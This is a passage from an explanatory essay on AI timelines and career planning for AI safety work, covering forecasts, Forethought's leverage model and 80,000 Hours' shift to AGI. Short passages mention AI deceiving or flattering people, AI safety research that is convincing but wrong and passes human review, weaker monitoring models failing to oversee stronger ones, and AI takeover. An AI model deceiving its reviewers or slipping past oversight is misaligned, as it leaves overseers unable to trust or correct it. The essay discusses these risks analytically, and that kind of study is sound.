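Planning for later dates also changes what people should learn. Ord would expect most of the current leaders, companies and technologies to still be in place if transformative AI came in 2028. By 2035, the United States would have a president nobody can predict today, and different companies might lead AI after a financial crash. China might have built a strong chip industry of its own, and widespread unemployment might have changed which AI regulations the public would accept.

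Ord therefore recommends being less enthusiastic about projects that depend on the details of today's world and spending less time on daily AI news. Expertise in one company's current safety policy may be useless by 2035, but knowledge of how governments regulate dangerous technologies will probably still be useful. People who want to be influential later should also avoid claims that would discredit them if AI took longer than they expected.

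These arguments don't make it safe to wait. Ord compares a politician who picks the most convenient plausible date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. The uncertainty about dates will probably last until the events themselves, when only crude responses will be possible.

### A message to career advisers

Ord thinks the world does too little to prepare for early transformative AI, but he suspects that people already working on AI safety focus on it too much. They may have gone beyond insuring against an early date and started to bet on one, though he admits that it is hard to know everything they are working on. He asks funders, career advisers and movement builders to consider the full mix of projects the community supports, and to include some that take five years or more.

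Advisers have a particular reason to think this way, because thousands of people may follow the same recommendation. Suppose 100 equally able newcomers share a forecast that slightly favours fast entry. If an adviser sends all 100 into jobs and short fellowships, the last few may add little, because others will have taken the best openings. In ten years the field may also lack people with deep training. Sending 80 into quick routes and 20 into longer ones could do more good, even though the adviser would have recommended a quick route to each of the 20 if considering them alone. Kidd had already told readers in 2023 to consider what would happen to the field if everyone followed his rule.

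People who gave early dates more weight objected to Ord's essay, including Ryan Greenblatt, who thought most people should still focus on those dates. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on early scenarios has special advantages but still wanted a balanced portfolio. The size of those advantages is disputed, and Forethought had published its estimates of leverage two months before Ord's essay.

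### After the forecasts moved

Kokotajlo's forecast changed soon after Ord used it. About two weeks after the essay, the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, announced in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its median dates for AI that matches top experts were now about a year and a half earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

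A much larger change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, assuming nobody substantially slowed development on purpose. The distribution in Ord's essay had given a 27% chance of reaching a similar threshold by 2028. On the new figures, a five-year book project begun in November 2026 would keep at most 35–65% of its value, compared with Ord's 80%.

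In the invented example of the job and the training, if there is a 35% chance that AGI arrives before the training pays off, the training must yield at least 3.1 units when AGI arrives later to beat the job's 2. If the chance is 65%, it must yield at least 5.7. That is a lot to expect from a typical degree, but not for someone who has no realistic chance of a useful job without one.

Other people have reacted less strongly to the same evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat less than 50% chance that AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it rules out superintelligence in 2027 or has no fallback in case superintelligence comes later. The essay is about how to handle superintelligence as a whole, but career plans can be judged the same way.

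### Where Kidd, Todd and Ord agree and differ

Kidd, Todd and Ord all reject planning only for the earliest plausible date, and each thinks some people should spend years preparing. They also agree that plans should depend on how likely different dates are, so none of them can defend a long training programme simply by pointing out that AGI might arrive late.

Kidd, Todd and Ord differ over what a person should choose. Kidd selects the plan that does best for one possible date, with some blending for safety. Todd gives more weight to seniority, and would set different target years for a student and a senior official even if they shared a forecast. Ord focuses most on what the whole community does, and only he argues that people already in the field may be neglecting slow work.

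A 22-year-old might have an offer of a six-year doctorate starting in 2027. Under Kidd's method, the student would compare the doctorate with the best plan for an earlier AGI date. Todd would probably suggest aiming for the early 2030s, which would make a degree ending in 2033 look rather slow and a one- or two-year route to a policy or engineering job more attractive. Ord would want at least some people like this student to accept, particularly if the offer was much better than their other options.

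A six-year PhD is less risky if the student can do useful safety research throughout than if they would spend four of those years on coursework and an unrelated thesis.

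## The case for keeping career advice broad

Ord asked the AI safety community to support slow projects as well as quick ones. Other critics have asked for different kinds of variety. Some wanted 80,000 Hours to keep advising people on many causes, including global health and animal welfare, whatever its staff thought about AGI. Others accept that advisers should concentrate on AI but think they steer too many newcomers towards research. A person can hold one of these views and reject the other, since an adviser who covers only AI could still recommend dozens of jobs.

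### The loss of a trusted adviser

When 80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI, a reader called Rocky posted an objection. Rocky thought the new work was valuable, and even exciting, but was "deeply saddened" to lose the old organisation. Over 13 years, it had refined its advice, earned people's trust and built strong search rankings. Someone who wanted to do good but had not settled on a cause could compare several there, and Rocky doubted that newer, smaller projects could replace 80,000 Hours soon.

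Rocky also thought the change might be a mistake even for people who cared mainly about AGI. If transformative AI was only five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to be doing their best work already, whether or not they believed the forecasts.

A staff member of 80,000 Hours largely agreed. The organisation had updated its material on nuclear and biological risks the year before, and had recently added some on mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. It would still cover such risks where they affected a world with fast AI progress. This is more reassuring for a virologist than for someone who wants to distribute malaria nets, because that work has no obvious connection to AI.

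Another reader found the announcement tone-deaf, because it was upbeat and barely acknowledged that it might hurt people who had given their careers to other causes. This reader used to recommend 80,000 Hours to anyone wondering what to do with their life, while mentioning that it focused a bit too much on AI, but now expected to send people elsewhere. The chief executive apologised for the hurt and thanked people working on global health and animal welfare, but did not change the decision. A third reader had found the tone clear and sober, and thought 80,000 Hours should do whatever it expected to help most, even if the effective altruism community preferred something else.

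### A separate name for the AGI work

Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AGI work under a new name and keep at least a small multi-cause service under the old one. Håkon Harnes asked whether 80,000 Hours had considered this, since visitors might be confused to find old pages about many causes beside new ones about AI. Harnes also worried that if AI levelled off at an impressive but not transformative level, people might distrust 80,000 Hours for years, a risk that a separate organisation could have taken instead. Another commenter thought this fear had quietly kept many effective altruists from focusing on AI.

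80,000 Hours replied that it had seriously considered a separate website and might still create one. But it had to decide what to do with its existing staff, website and contacts, and a second site would not have given it more writers. It also wanted to be candid with every visitor about how urgent its staff thought AI was.

Candour is a good reason to put AI at the top of the home page, but a weaker reason to stop researching other careers, because an adviser can tell a client that AI matters most and still help them find a job in malaria prevention. The decision to stop depended more on a lack of staff. 80,000 Hours has grown since then, but a hiring post by its website director (Koehler, 2026) still described staff capacity as one of its biggest bottlenecks. An organisation that keeps finding more to do on AI may never have staff to spare for other subjects.

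80,000 Hours also pointed out that its old material would stay online, so someone who doubted that AI would have much effect for decades could still read about pandemics, nuclear weapons, factory farming or how to choose a career. General advice on comparing jobs should last, but advice on which animal charities are hiring, or what a government health department pays, goes out of date within a few years if nobody revises it. Even in its priority area, 80,000 Hours has left its 2023 passage on doctorates and timelines unchanged.

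### The route into effective altruism

Harnes asked what would happen to people who came to effective altruism through a more intuitive cause, such as global health, and only later took AI risk seriously. If they arrived at a website about AGI and found the subject too speculative, they might leave for good. A narrower focus could therefore eventually reduce the number of people working on AI as well.

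80,000 Hours had been one of the main ways into the movement. In the 2024 EA Survey, which 80,000 Hours quotes in its review, 59% of respondents said it was important for getting them involved, the highest share for any answer. 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good, the second-highest share. Another commenter cited survey results in which about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have joined if the movement had not worked on their top cause.

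The chief executive replied that 80,000 Hours existed to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to recruit effective altruists. A critic answered that it recruited a great many of them anyway. The website's director guessed that 80,000 Hours would contribute at least slightly less to the movement's growth than it otherwise would have, and had dropped an update to a page about building effective altruism. But the site would still link to the community and explain its ideas. The director also hoped the new focus would attract older people and those already interested in AI, some of whom might join the community later.

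So far there is little sign that fewer people are finding the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that 25% more people engaged with its work in 2025, and its newsletter was about to reach 64,000 subscribers. These figures don't measure how many people came through 80,000 Hours or which causes interested them, so growth elsewhere could hide a decline in that route. The 2024 survey took place before the change, so a later survey with the same questions would be a much better test.

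### Whether 80,000 Hours should have asked first

Some readers objected more to how 80,000 Hours made the change than to the change itself. One young reader, who had moved from clinical medicine towards biosecurity with help from its career coaching, complained that it had not publicly warned of the change or consulted the community. Many introductory courses on effective altruism relied on 80,000 Hours' pages, and their organisers now had to check whether the links and recommendations still suited their students. The reader also feared that impressionable students would feel pressure to work on AI before they were ready to question the arguments.

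One person replied that effective altruist organisations had favoured AI for years, and that it was better to say so bluntly so newcomers could make an informed choice. The young reader found this partly persuasive. Another person thought that advance notice would have done little beyond softening the shock, and that consulting the whole community would have taken a lot of work. The reader answered that a few months' notice would have given other advisers time to prepare for the people 80,000 Hours no longer served.

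Giving other groups notice of a decision is much easier than consulting them about it. 80,000 Hours could have decided privately and still told course organisers and other advisers a few weeks before the announcement. It said it published the strategy partly so that others could assess it and coordinate their own plans, but by then they could only react to a decision already made.

When someone raised a similar problem, Jess Binksmith, the chief of staff at 80,000 Hours, suggested that course organisers could offer students a choice of career advisers, encourage them to attend community conferences, and add more caveats when recommending 80,000 Hours material. This is sensible, but it leaves volunteers to do some of the sorting that a single multi-cause website used to do for them.

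### A commitment to change back

One commenter asked 80,000 Hours to promise publicly that it would return to a broader focus if its expectations about AGI turned out to be wrong. For example, it could agree to change course if annual investment in AI fell below a certain level, or if models failed to pass a certain benchmark by 2030. The commenter left the numbers to 80,000 Hours. Such a promise would reassure people working on other causes that a temporary emergency would not permanently take over the movement.

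80,000 Hours told critics that it would keep assessing its own performance, any unexpected downsides, and whether events matched its expectations. In its May 2026 strategy, it also left open the possibility of changing its focus, but it has still not published an investment level, benchmark or date that would trigger a return to broader advice.

A fixed rule would have drawbacks. Models might fail a particular benchmark for a minor technical reason while AI transformed the economy, or pass it and still be much less useful than expected. A test based only on AI progress would also leave out much of the case for the strategy, since 80,000 Hours argued for the same focus even if AGI arrived as late as 2040. AI progress has sped up since the commenter made the proposal, so a rule triggered by a slowdown would probably not have applied yet.

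80,000 Hours could instead have promised to broaden its focus again once the shortage it gave as a reason for narrowing had eased. For example, it could have agreed to resume research on other careers once it had a certain number of writers covering AI, or once so many people worked on AI safety that one more made little difference. Or it could have set a date for a public review and said in advance what it would measure. Critics could then have judged the results without agreeing with 80,000 Hours about when AGI would come.

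### What other advisers did

In the announcement, Bowerman and colleagues named other organisations readers could turn to, including Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, and suggested that someone might found a new one for careers in biosecurity or nuclear security. It is unclear whether anyone has.

Probably Good, which gives career advice across many causes, has grown quickly from a small base. *We grew ~10x last year, and are now planning for the next 10x* (2026) reports that it helped more than 85 people move into high-impact careers in about a year and a half. That is 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period, which implies about five people in that period. Probably Good restarted its advising almost from scratch, hired two advisers and held more than 500 calls. The first employee of FarmKind, which raises money for charities that help farmed animals, found FarmKind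 through Probably Good, so at least one of the people it helped did not go into AI.

Probably Good received the grant that paid for this expansion in late 2024, several months before 80,000 Hours announced its change, so the change did not start the expansion. Some people may have come to Probably Good later because 80,000 Hours had become narrower, but Probably Good doesn't say so, and it describes its estimates of what people would have done without its help as very much a work in progress.

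It is also still much smaller than 80,000 Hours. Its job board gets over 150,000 clicks a year, about a sixth of what the 80,000 Hours board got in 2024, and its newsletter has about 13,000 subscribers. It paused its headhunting and workshops so its advisers could focus on individual calls.

High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people change careers, estimated that it supported more than 50 moves into high-impact work in 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. It has since hired two directors. CEA revived a job board covering several causes in early 2025. *Product Lead, Opportunities Board*, a later CEA job advertisement, reports that the board's monthly visitors had risen from around 1,500 to around 7,900. According to *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* (2026), staff at 80,000 Hours and Probably Good shared knowledge, figures and job listings with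 the team, so 80,000 Hours has helped others do some of the work it gave up.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, paid for Probably Good's expansion and gave High Impact Professionals enough money for another two years. It was funding both broad advice and advice focused on AGI. But if it lost interest in broad advice, several of the alternatives that 80,000 Hours' critics now rely on could shrink at once.

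### What happened to 80,000 Hours' audience

Critics predicted that a narrower organisation would reach fewer people. The available figures are mixed and don't all cover the same periods. The 2024 figures below and the podcast's mid-2025 pace come from 80,000 Hours' review. The advising target comes from its half-year update, and the later website and newsletter figures come from *Open position*, its spring 2026 job advertisement.

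| Measure | 2024 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 6.6 million | 3.5 million a year |
| Newsletter subscribers | 562,535 | About 500,000 |
| Podcast listening and viewing | About 375,000 hours | 560,000 hours a year, at the pace of June 2025 |
| Advising calls | 1,317 | About 300 planned for the first quarter of 2026 |

Website visits fell by almost half, which 80,000 Hours mainly blames on its decision to spend less on attracting newsletter subscribers. That is plausible, given the large cut to its marketing budget at around the same time. Some people may also now ask a chatbot for career advice instead. The new focus may have driven away readers interested in other causes, but nobody outside 80,000 Hours can separate its effect from the others using the published totals.

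The newsletter figures are harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours wrote that the list grew more slowly in 2025, yet its later subscriber figure is lower than the one for 2024. Staff may have rounded the later figure down or removed inactive addresses.

By September 2025, people had already spent more than twice as much time on 80,000 Hours' content that year as in all of 2024, mostly because of its videos. Its film about the *AI 2027* scenario has since passed 10 million views. By these measures, 80,000 Hours reaches more people now than it did when its focus was broader, although watching a half-hour film about AI is a much smaller step than changing career.

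There are no public figures on how many people who cared about other causes stopped using 80,000 Hours, how many of them found help elsewhere, or how many newcomers took up AI safety because of the change. Without these figures, neither the critics nor 80,000 Hours can show whether the change did more good than harm.

### Too many aspiring researchers

In October 2025, a former technical researcher argued that more people in AI safety should try jobs other than research. The writer had almost turned down an offer to co-direct the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which supports newcomers to the field, but came to regard the job as at least ten times as good as the alternative. A year later the writer was managing hiring, programmes and events at a larger research organisation.

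The writer thought too many people were competing for the same places because most general advice told them to do technical or governance research. Fellowships such as MATS, the writer said, received thousands of applications per round for fewer than 30 places each. MATS offers far more places than that, though competition for them is still fierce. Meanwhile, organisations were struggling to hire people to manage researchers and run programmes. A researcher who tried such a job for a year could learn to manage people and budgets, then return to research.

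The writer also thought that AI companies might automate research and engineering sooner than managing people or setting an organisation's strategy. The writer acknowledged that early automation could also be a reason to do research first, while human researchers can still contribute, and advised people with an unusually good research record to consider staying where they were.

Two readers asked for evidence that the other jobs were less competitive. Research usually requires technical training, while almost anyone who wants to help with AI safety can apply to run events or write for the public. An employer might struggle to find a good operations director and still receive hundreds of applications.

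Someone who had completed Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for students not yet at university, spent the next six months applying to other fellowships without success. They thought AI safety programmes were designed to select and produce researchers, so people with other talents dropped out early. Organisations then filled many of their management and advocacy jobs with former researchers, because few other candidates were left.

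80,000 Hours has partly answered this complaint. In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026), it said that organisations struggled to hire research managers, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves. It added that former project managers and executive coaches could do the job well without being great researchers. In April, Gertler's *Building the field of AI safety* (2026) recommended careers in communications, operations and strategy. Todd's book, published in May, also recommended government work.

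80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, in which AI safety organisations had the most trouble filling senior management and operations jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a good supply of young technical researchers but a shortage of senior people who could mentor them. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board, found that employers hiring leaders most often wanted management skills combined with operations, strategy or policy skills, and that research skills mattered little for those jobs. Advertisements are only a rough guide, since they show what employers ask for and not whom they hire.

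This newer advice helps a 40-year-old charity director more than a 21-year-old student. A student can't become a chief operating officer in three months, and research fellowships may still be their clearest way in. Advisers could also overcrowd operations by recommending it to everyone who would previously have tried research. They would do better to match people to different jobs and keep checking which jobs employers can't fill.

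Some people want newcomers to work on a wider range of problems, as well as in a wider range of jobs. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) proposed that effective altruists help society through the transition to AGI but look well beyond traditional AI safety. Neglected subjects included the welfare of AI systems, the character that developers give them, and their power to persuade people. This would give philosophers and psychologists who are convinced about AGI more ways to contribute, but it would not satisfy Rocky, who wanted an adviser for people who are unconvinced.

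When another critic accused 80,000 Hours of treating the question of how to do the most good as settled, its website director replied that the chief executive had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, including coups by people using AI, the rights of digital minds and the loss of human control. The director also worried that people would take any job with "AI safety" in its title without asking whether it would help. To discourage this, the website's internal strategy aimed to teach readers to compare how much good different jobs would do, even though a simpler message about AI might have attracted more readers.

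## Whether one person can do more if AGI comes early

Greenblatt and Levin both argue that a person's work does more good if AGI comes early. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill questioned this in their January 2026 note for Forethought, a research organisation. They concluded that some people have more leverage if AGI comes early and others have less, depending on what they work on and whether they contribute labour or money.

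### Three dates for automated AI research

Taylor and MacAskill compared three cases, in which AI companies fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They set aside how likely each case is.

In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies would very probably get there first, and its systems would then improve rapidly, mainly through better software. Most governments and industries would have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreement would cover it. In the 2035 case, China might lead, especially if it could make its own advanced chips, and new companies or a government project might have overtaken today's leaders. People would also have had a decade to get used to AI at about its current level. In the 2045 case, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. AI would probably improve more slowly after automation, which could leave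 time to use human-level AI systems for safety work.

Taylor and MacAskill published the note almost two years before the end of 2027. Someone choosing a career in December 2026 has about 13 months until then.

### How to compare an early date with a later one

Forethought measures the value of the future on a scale from 0, if AI takes over, to 1, for the best future people could achieve. The expected value is the chance of avoiding a takeover multiplied by the value of a future without one. As a made-up example, an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover and a value of 0.5 without one would give an expected value of 0.4.

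A person can try to raise either number. Takeover impact is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. In the example, cutting the risk by 1 percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. Trajectory impact is the improvement in a future without takeover multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power would count as trajectory impact. If it raised the value of that future from 0.5 to 0.51, it would add 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008.

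People who argue for focusing on early dates often consider only how much risk they could remove. But preventing a takeover does less good if the future then goes badly for some other reason. Suppose a person could reduce takeover risk by r27 in the 2027 case and r35 in the 2035 case, and a future without takeover is worth V27 or V35. The earlier case offers more leverage if

r27 × V27 > r35 × V35, or r27 > r35 × (V35 ÷ V27).

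Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the future is worth about 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, so V35 ÷ V27 is about 1.3–1.5. The earlier date offers more leverage only if someone who could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case could cut it by more than 1.3–1.5 points in the 2027 case.

A career choice also depends on how likely each case is. If the 2035 case is twice as likely, the bar doubles to 2.6–3.0 points. In *Timelines to what?*, Levin gives work before 2029 a threefold multiplier. That would only just clear the higher bar, even if the whole difference came from removing more risk. Levin adapted the figure from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question.

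Forecasts can put the bar above or below 1 point. Greenblatt's spring estimate for Redwood Research gave about a 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028. The doubled bar applies to someone who accepts this estimate, treats the years through 2028 as the early case and gives the 2035 case 52%. Lermen (2026) quotes Jack Clark's estimate of 60% by the same date, which would put the bar at about 0.9–1.0 points, even if the other 40% all went to the 2035 case. A person who could remove the same amount of risk in both cases should then lean slightly towards the early one.

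### The guesses behind the 30–50%

Taylor and MacAskill estimated the value of each future by guessing how likely it was to meet each of four conditions that they thought a near-best future would require. For each condition, they assumed that AI had not taken over and that the conditions listed before it had been met.

| Condition | Taylor, 2027 case | Taylor, 2035 case | MacAskill, 2027 case | MacAskill, 2035 case |
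|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| People reflect well on their values and reach good compromises | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| All four together | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

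Dividing the 2035 result by the 2027 result gives about 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill, which is where the 30–50% comes from.

Taylor and MacAskill's guesses about values and reflection affect their result more than extreme concentration of power does, though they name concentration as the main reason an early future is worth less. If they had given those two conditions the same chances in both cases, the 2035 future would be worth only about 4% more on Taylor's figures and 6% more on MacAskill's. This is partly because they count only rule by fewer than 20 people as extreme concentration, and both thought that rule by a somewhat larger group would make good values less likely.

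China's growing influence also offsets much of the benefit of waiting. In the 2027 case, Taylor gave the United States an 85% chance of an overwhelming lead and a 22% risk of a coup if it had one, which adds about 19 percentage points to the risk of extreme concentration of power. In the 2035 case, the figures are 55% and 10%, which add 5.5 points. But the chance of an overwhelming Chinese lead rises from 10% to 30%. In both cases, Taylor put the risk of extreme concentration at 50% if China had such a lead, so China's share of the risk grows from 5 to 15 points. The total risk falls only from about 24% to about 20%.

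Taylor's four estimates for 2045 (75%, 95%, 55% and 40%) multiply to about 0.157, but Forethought printed 0.14. With the correct product, Taylor's figures make the future worth about 75% more in the 2035 case than in the 2045 case, not 93% more. The error doesn't affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

All of these numbers are estimates, and Taylor and MacAskill say that several are guesses they can't fully explain. In the 2027 case, Taylor's total is almost five times MacAskill's. Both had expected the future to be worth more if AGI came later, but became much less sure after considering China. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the earliest date look best. They care more about the method than the result, because the method makes people consider what happens after they prevent a takeover.

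### Workers, funders and people trying to improve the future

Forethought thinks experienced people who can work on takeover risk immediately could plausibly meet the threshold, and should focus on AGI arriving at the early end of a range from 2 to 10 years away. If AGI comes late, governments and philanthropists will have had longer to notice the danger, and may remove much of it without help from the people now working on AI safety, leaving them less risk to reduce.

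The main counterargument is that the field can grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would have about two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027. That growth would strengthen the movement without necessarily making any one member more important. A researcher who joins now might lead a team by 2035, but might also be one of six people able to do the job.

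Forethought thinks funders should aim closer to 2035. New organisations need time to hire and train people, so a foundation would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. If AI improved more slowly after automating AI R&D, funders might also be able to pay for research by many AI systems that people could still control. Once one AI system can do a job, a funder can run many copies of it without recruiting anyone. By the same reasoning, a software engineer who plans to help mainly by donating has less reason to hurry than one who plans to test AI models.

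Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve a future without takeover focus on scenarios where AGI arrives more than ten years from now. This work has value only if people avoid a takeover, which Forethought considers more likely if AGI comes later. If the chance of avoiding one were 60% with early AGI and 80% with late AGI, the same improvement would be worth a third more in the late case.

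Forethought expects takeover risk to be higher when AI improves quickly, because many safety plans use weaker, trusted models to watch or train stronger ones. A large jump in ability could make the weaker models useless. But today's systems learn from human writing, which may make it easier to give them human values. If a different kind of system replaced them before 2045, waiting could make AI more dangerous.

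Forethought is also unsure whether people could improve the future more if AGI comes late. They would understand the problems better, but might have less access to decision-makers. Some people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, but they would have more trouble influencing a government project, especially China's.

A commenter on Ord's essay thought that researchers working on problems other than alignment rarely consider how to solve them if AGI comes soon. The commenter's best answer then was to pause AI development. Someone worried about the concentration of power might therefore help most by campaigning for a pause if AGI comes early, and by studying how to share power if it comes late.

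The 2045 recommendation also doesn't account for how likely the 2045 case is. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that one of them, Brendan Halstead, gave an 80% chance of an "automated coder" by January 2035 if development went as fast as technically possible. An automated coder is AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. Fully automated AI R&D is harder, so the chance of it coming after 2035 should be higher than 20%. But someone who thinks the 2045 case is half as likely as the 2035 case would need to do twice as much good in it to justify planning for it.

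### Delaney's reasons for choosing early or late dates

People in AI safety were discussing this question before ChatGPT appeared. In November 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo asked *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* One person who answered expected to have little influence if AGI arrived very soon, so they preferred to plan for dates 4 to 25 years away. Another suggested that AI safety might be neglected if AGI came very early or very late, because a long slump in AI could discredit the people who had warned about AGI.

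Oscar Delaney, who had commented on a draft of Forethought's note, published a longer list in spring 2026. Its reasons for choosing early dates include neglectedness, the postponement argument, and the claim that it is easier to predict which companies, governments and technologies will matter if AGI comes soon.

One person may instead be able to do more if AGI comes later, since many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years. Some work, such as certain international agreements, may also have to happen in stages. Delaney adds that if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept AI safety rules, political work may go better under a later government. The best possible futures may also be easier to reach with more time, though Delaney shares Forethought's concern about autocracies leading AI development.

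A person's estimate of the danger can support either side. Suppose someone gives early AGI a 25% chance and thinks it would bring a 40% risk of catastrophe, compared with 5% if AGI came later. Early AGI then contributes 10 percentage points of risk and later AGI 3.75, so almost three-quarters of the total risk comes from early AGI, even though this person thinks it is unlikely. Delaney calls the resulting argument for focusing on early AGI "firefighting".

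A pessimist who thinks catastrophe is almost certain if AGI comes early could reach the opposite conclusion, that a person might do more good by preparing for a later date, when people would have a reasonable chance. Delaney refers to the "logistic success curve", an S-shaped curve on which extra effort changes the odds most when success and failure are about equally likely. If the risk of catastrophe is p, a small effort changes it in proportion to p × (1 − p). In the example where the risk is 40% with early AGI and 5% with late AGI, the same effort changes the risk about five times as much in the early case. If the risks were 99% and 70%, it would change the risk about 21 times as much in the late case.

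Delaney finds the arguments for early dates a bit stronger overall, and suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. That date would be around 2029 in Greenblatt's spring estimate for fully automated AI R&D, and between 2031 and 2038 in Ord's forecast for transformative AI. In August, Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that full automation might come around 2030 or 2031.

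Delaney considers the 30th percentile a simplification and, like Todd, thinks people should target different dates even if they agree on the forecast. Delaney thinks employees of AI companies and people in key government jobs should focus on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones. A commenter wanted a table showing how useful each kind of work would be for each date, since work that is useful for every date would suit people who are very uncertain.

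### Whether AI could finish slow research

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post from April 2025, argues that a long research project can still be useful if AGI arrives before anyone can finish it. Comparisons of early and late dates often assume such a project would be worthless, but future AI systems could take over the unfinished work. People can help by developing a promising idea far enough to tell an AI system what to pursue. Otherwise they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which research matters.

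The post applies this mainly to agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an intelligent system forms beliefs, pursues goals and makes choices. Human researchers might need decades to turn such theory into a safety method. If AI could do it in a year, a half-developed theory might be useful even if AGI were certain to come soon.

One commenter thought that short timelines would still make long-term research less useful, probably by a factor of 10. In the earlier example, a doctorate worth 10 units and a quick route worth 4 were equally good if early AGI had a 60% chance. If an unfinished doctorate kept a tenth of its value, the doctorate would be worth 4.6 units on average at that probability, and the quick route would be better only if the chance of early AGI rose above about 67%. If the commenter's guess is right, the value of unfinished work therefore strengthens the case for long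 projects only slightly.

The same commenter noted that working on theory takes time away from policy and from testing current models, and that a mistaken theory could mislead AI researchers. Others asked who would tell the AI to continue the work. AI companies control most of the necessary computing power and might ignore a theory that their leaders did not respect. Someone replied that outside researchers could use publicly available models. That would work less well if companies did not release their best models, or if AI improved so quickly that a model released three months late was far behind.

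In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested something close to this handover. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. For seven of these, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas. The agents started from these ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets of runs performed about equally well.

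This is evidence that current AI doesn't need a person to supply the starting idea when a problem has clear tests. The agents in both groups began by reading a survey of published work, so the result doesn't show that earlier human research was useless. Agent foundations has no comparable set of tests, so AI may benefit more from human guidance there.

AI may also be harder to trust on such problems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI could produce convincing but wrong safety research even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. If developers train it to satisfy human reviewers, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Physicists can often correct a bad theory with further experiments, but people might discover a mistake about the safety of a very powerful AI only after releasing it. An AI system could therefore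 complete someone's unfinished theory incorrectly without anyone noticing.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more optimistic about automating experiments than conceptual work, because people have a good record of judging ordinary science. The author hopes that automating experiments will make the rest easier to automate. AI already seems to be improving in this order. In spring 2026, Greenblatt found that poor judgement was the biggest obstacle to automating small safety projects. By August, according to Lifland and colleagues, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research in preliminary results, though the tasks had answers that people could check.

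This is a reason for someone who chooses slow research to publish partial results and explain them clearly, instead of saving everything for a final thesis. It is also a reason to learn to supervise AI systems that do research. One commenter expected a period when AI could do research but not manage it, and companies would hire human experts to direct many AI agents. A doctoral student with a good publication record might get such a job before finishing the degree.

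### Which estimates would change a career choice

The table below applies Forethought's method to three invented people who want to reduce takeover risk. It assumes the future is worth 40% more in the 2035 case, the middle of Forethought's range. In one forecast, the early case has a 26% chance and the 2035 case has a 52% chance, so the bar is 2.8. In the other, the chances are 60% for the early case and 40% for the 2035 case, which lowers the bar to about 0.9.

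| Person | Risk removed in the early case for each point removed in the 2035 case | Better focus at 26% and 52% | Better focus at 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced model tester at an AI company | 4 points | Early | Early |
| Policy researcher with two years' experience | 1 point | 2035 | Early |
| First-year university student | 0.2 points | 2035 | 2035 |

Only the policy researcher's choice depends on the forecast. Under both forecasts, the tester should focus on the early case and the student on 2035. If the future were equally valuable in both cases, none of the entries would change. So the guesses about values and reflection that Taylor and MacAskill found difficult matter less here than the forecast and what each person can do.

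Changing the kind of work could matter more. If the tester switched to work on preventing coups, Forethought's reasoning would favour later dates, though the tester's access to an AI company would still be most useful soon. Under the more urgent forecast, the student's answer would change if a few months of training could make them as useful in the early case as in the later one.

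## Whether newcomers can become useful quickly and find jobs

Fast entry works only if newcomers can do useful work after a few months of training and organisations have jobs and supervisors for them. Employers' answers suggest that it suits people who bring a skill from another field much better than people who still have to learn one.

### What employers wanted in 2024

MATS interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which reports on these interviews, describes three types of researcher. Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Connectors think up new theories and research directions and work out how to test them. Amplifiers understand the research but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

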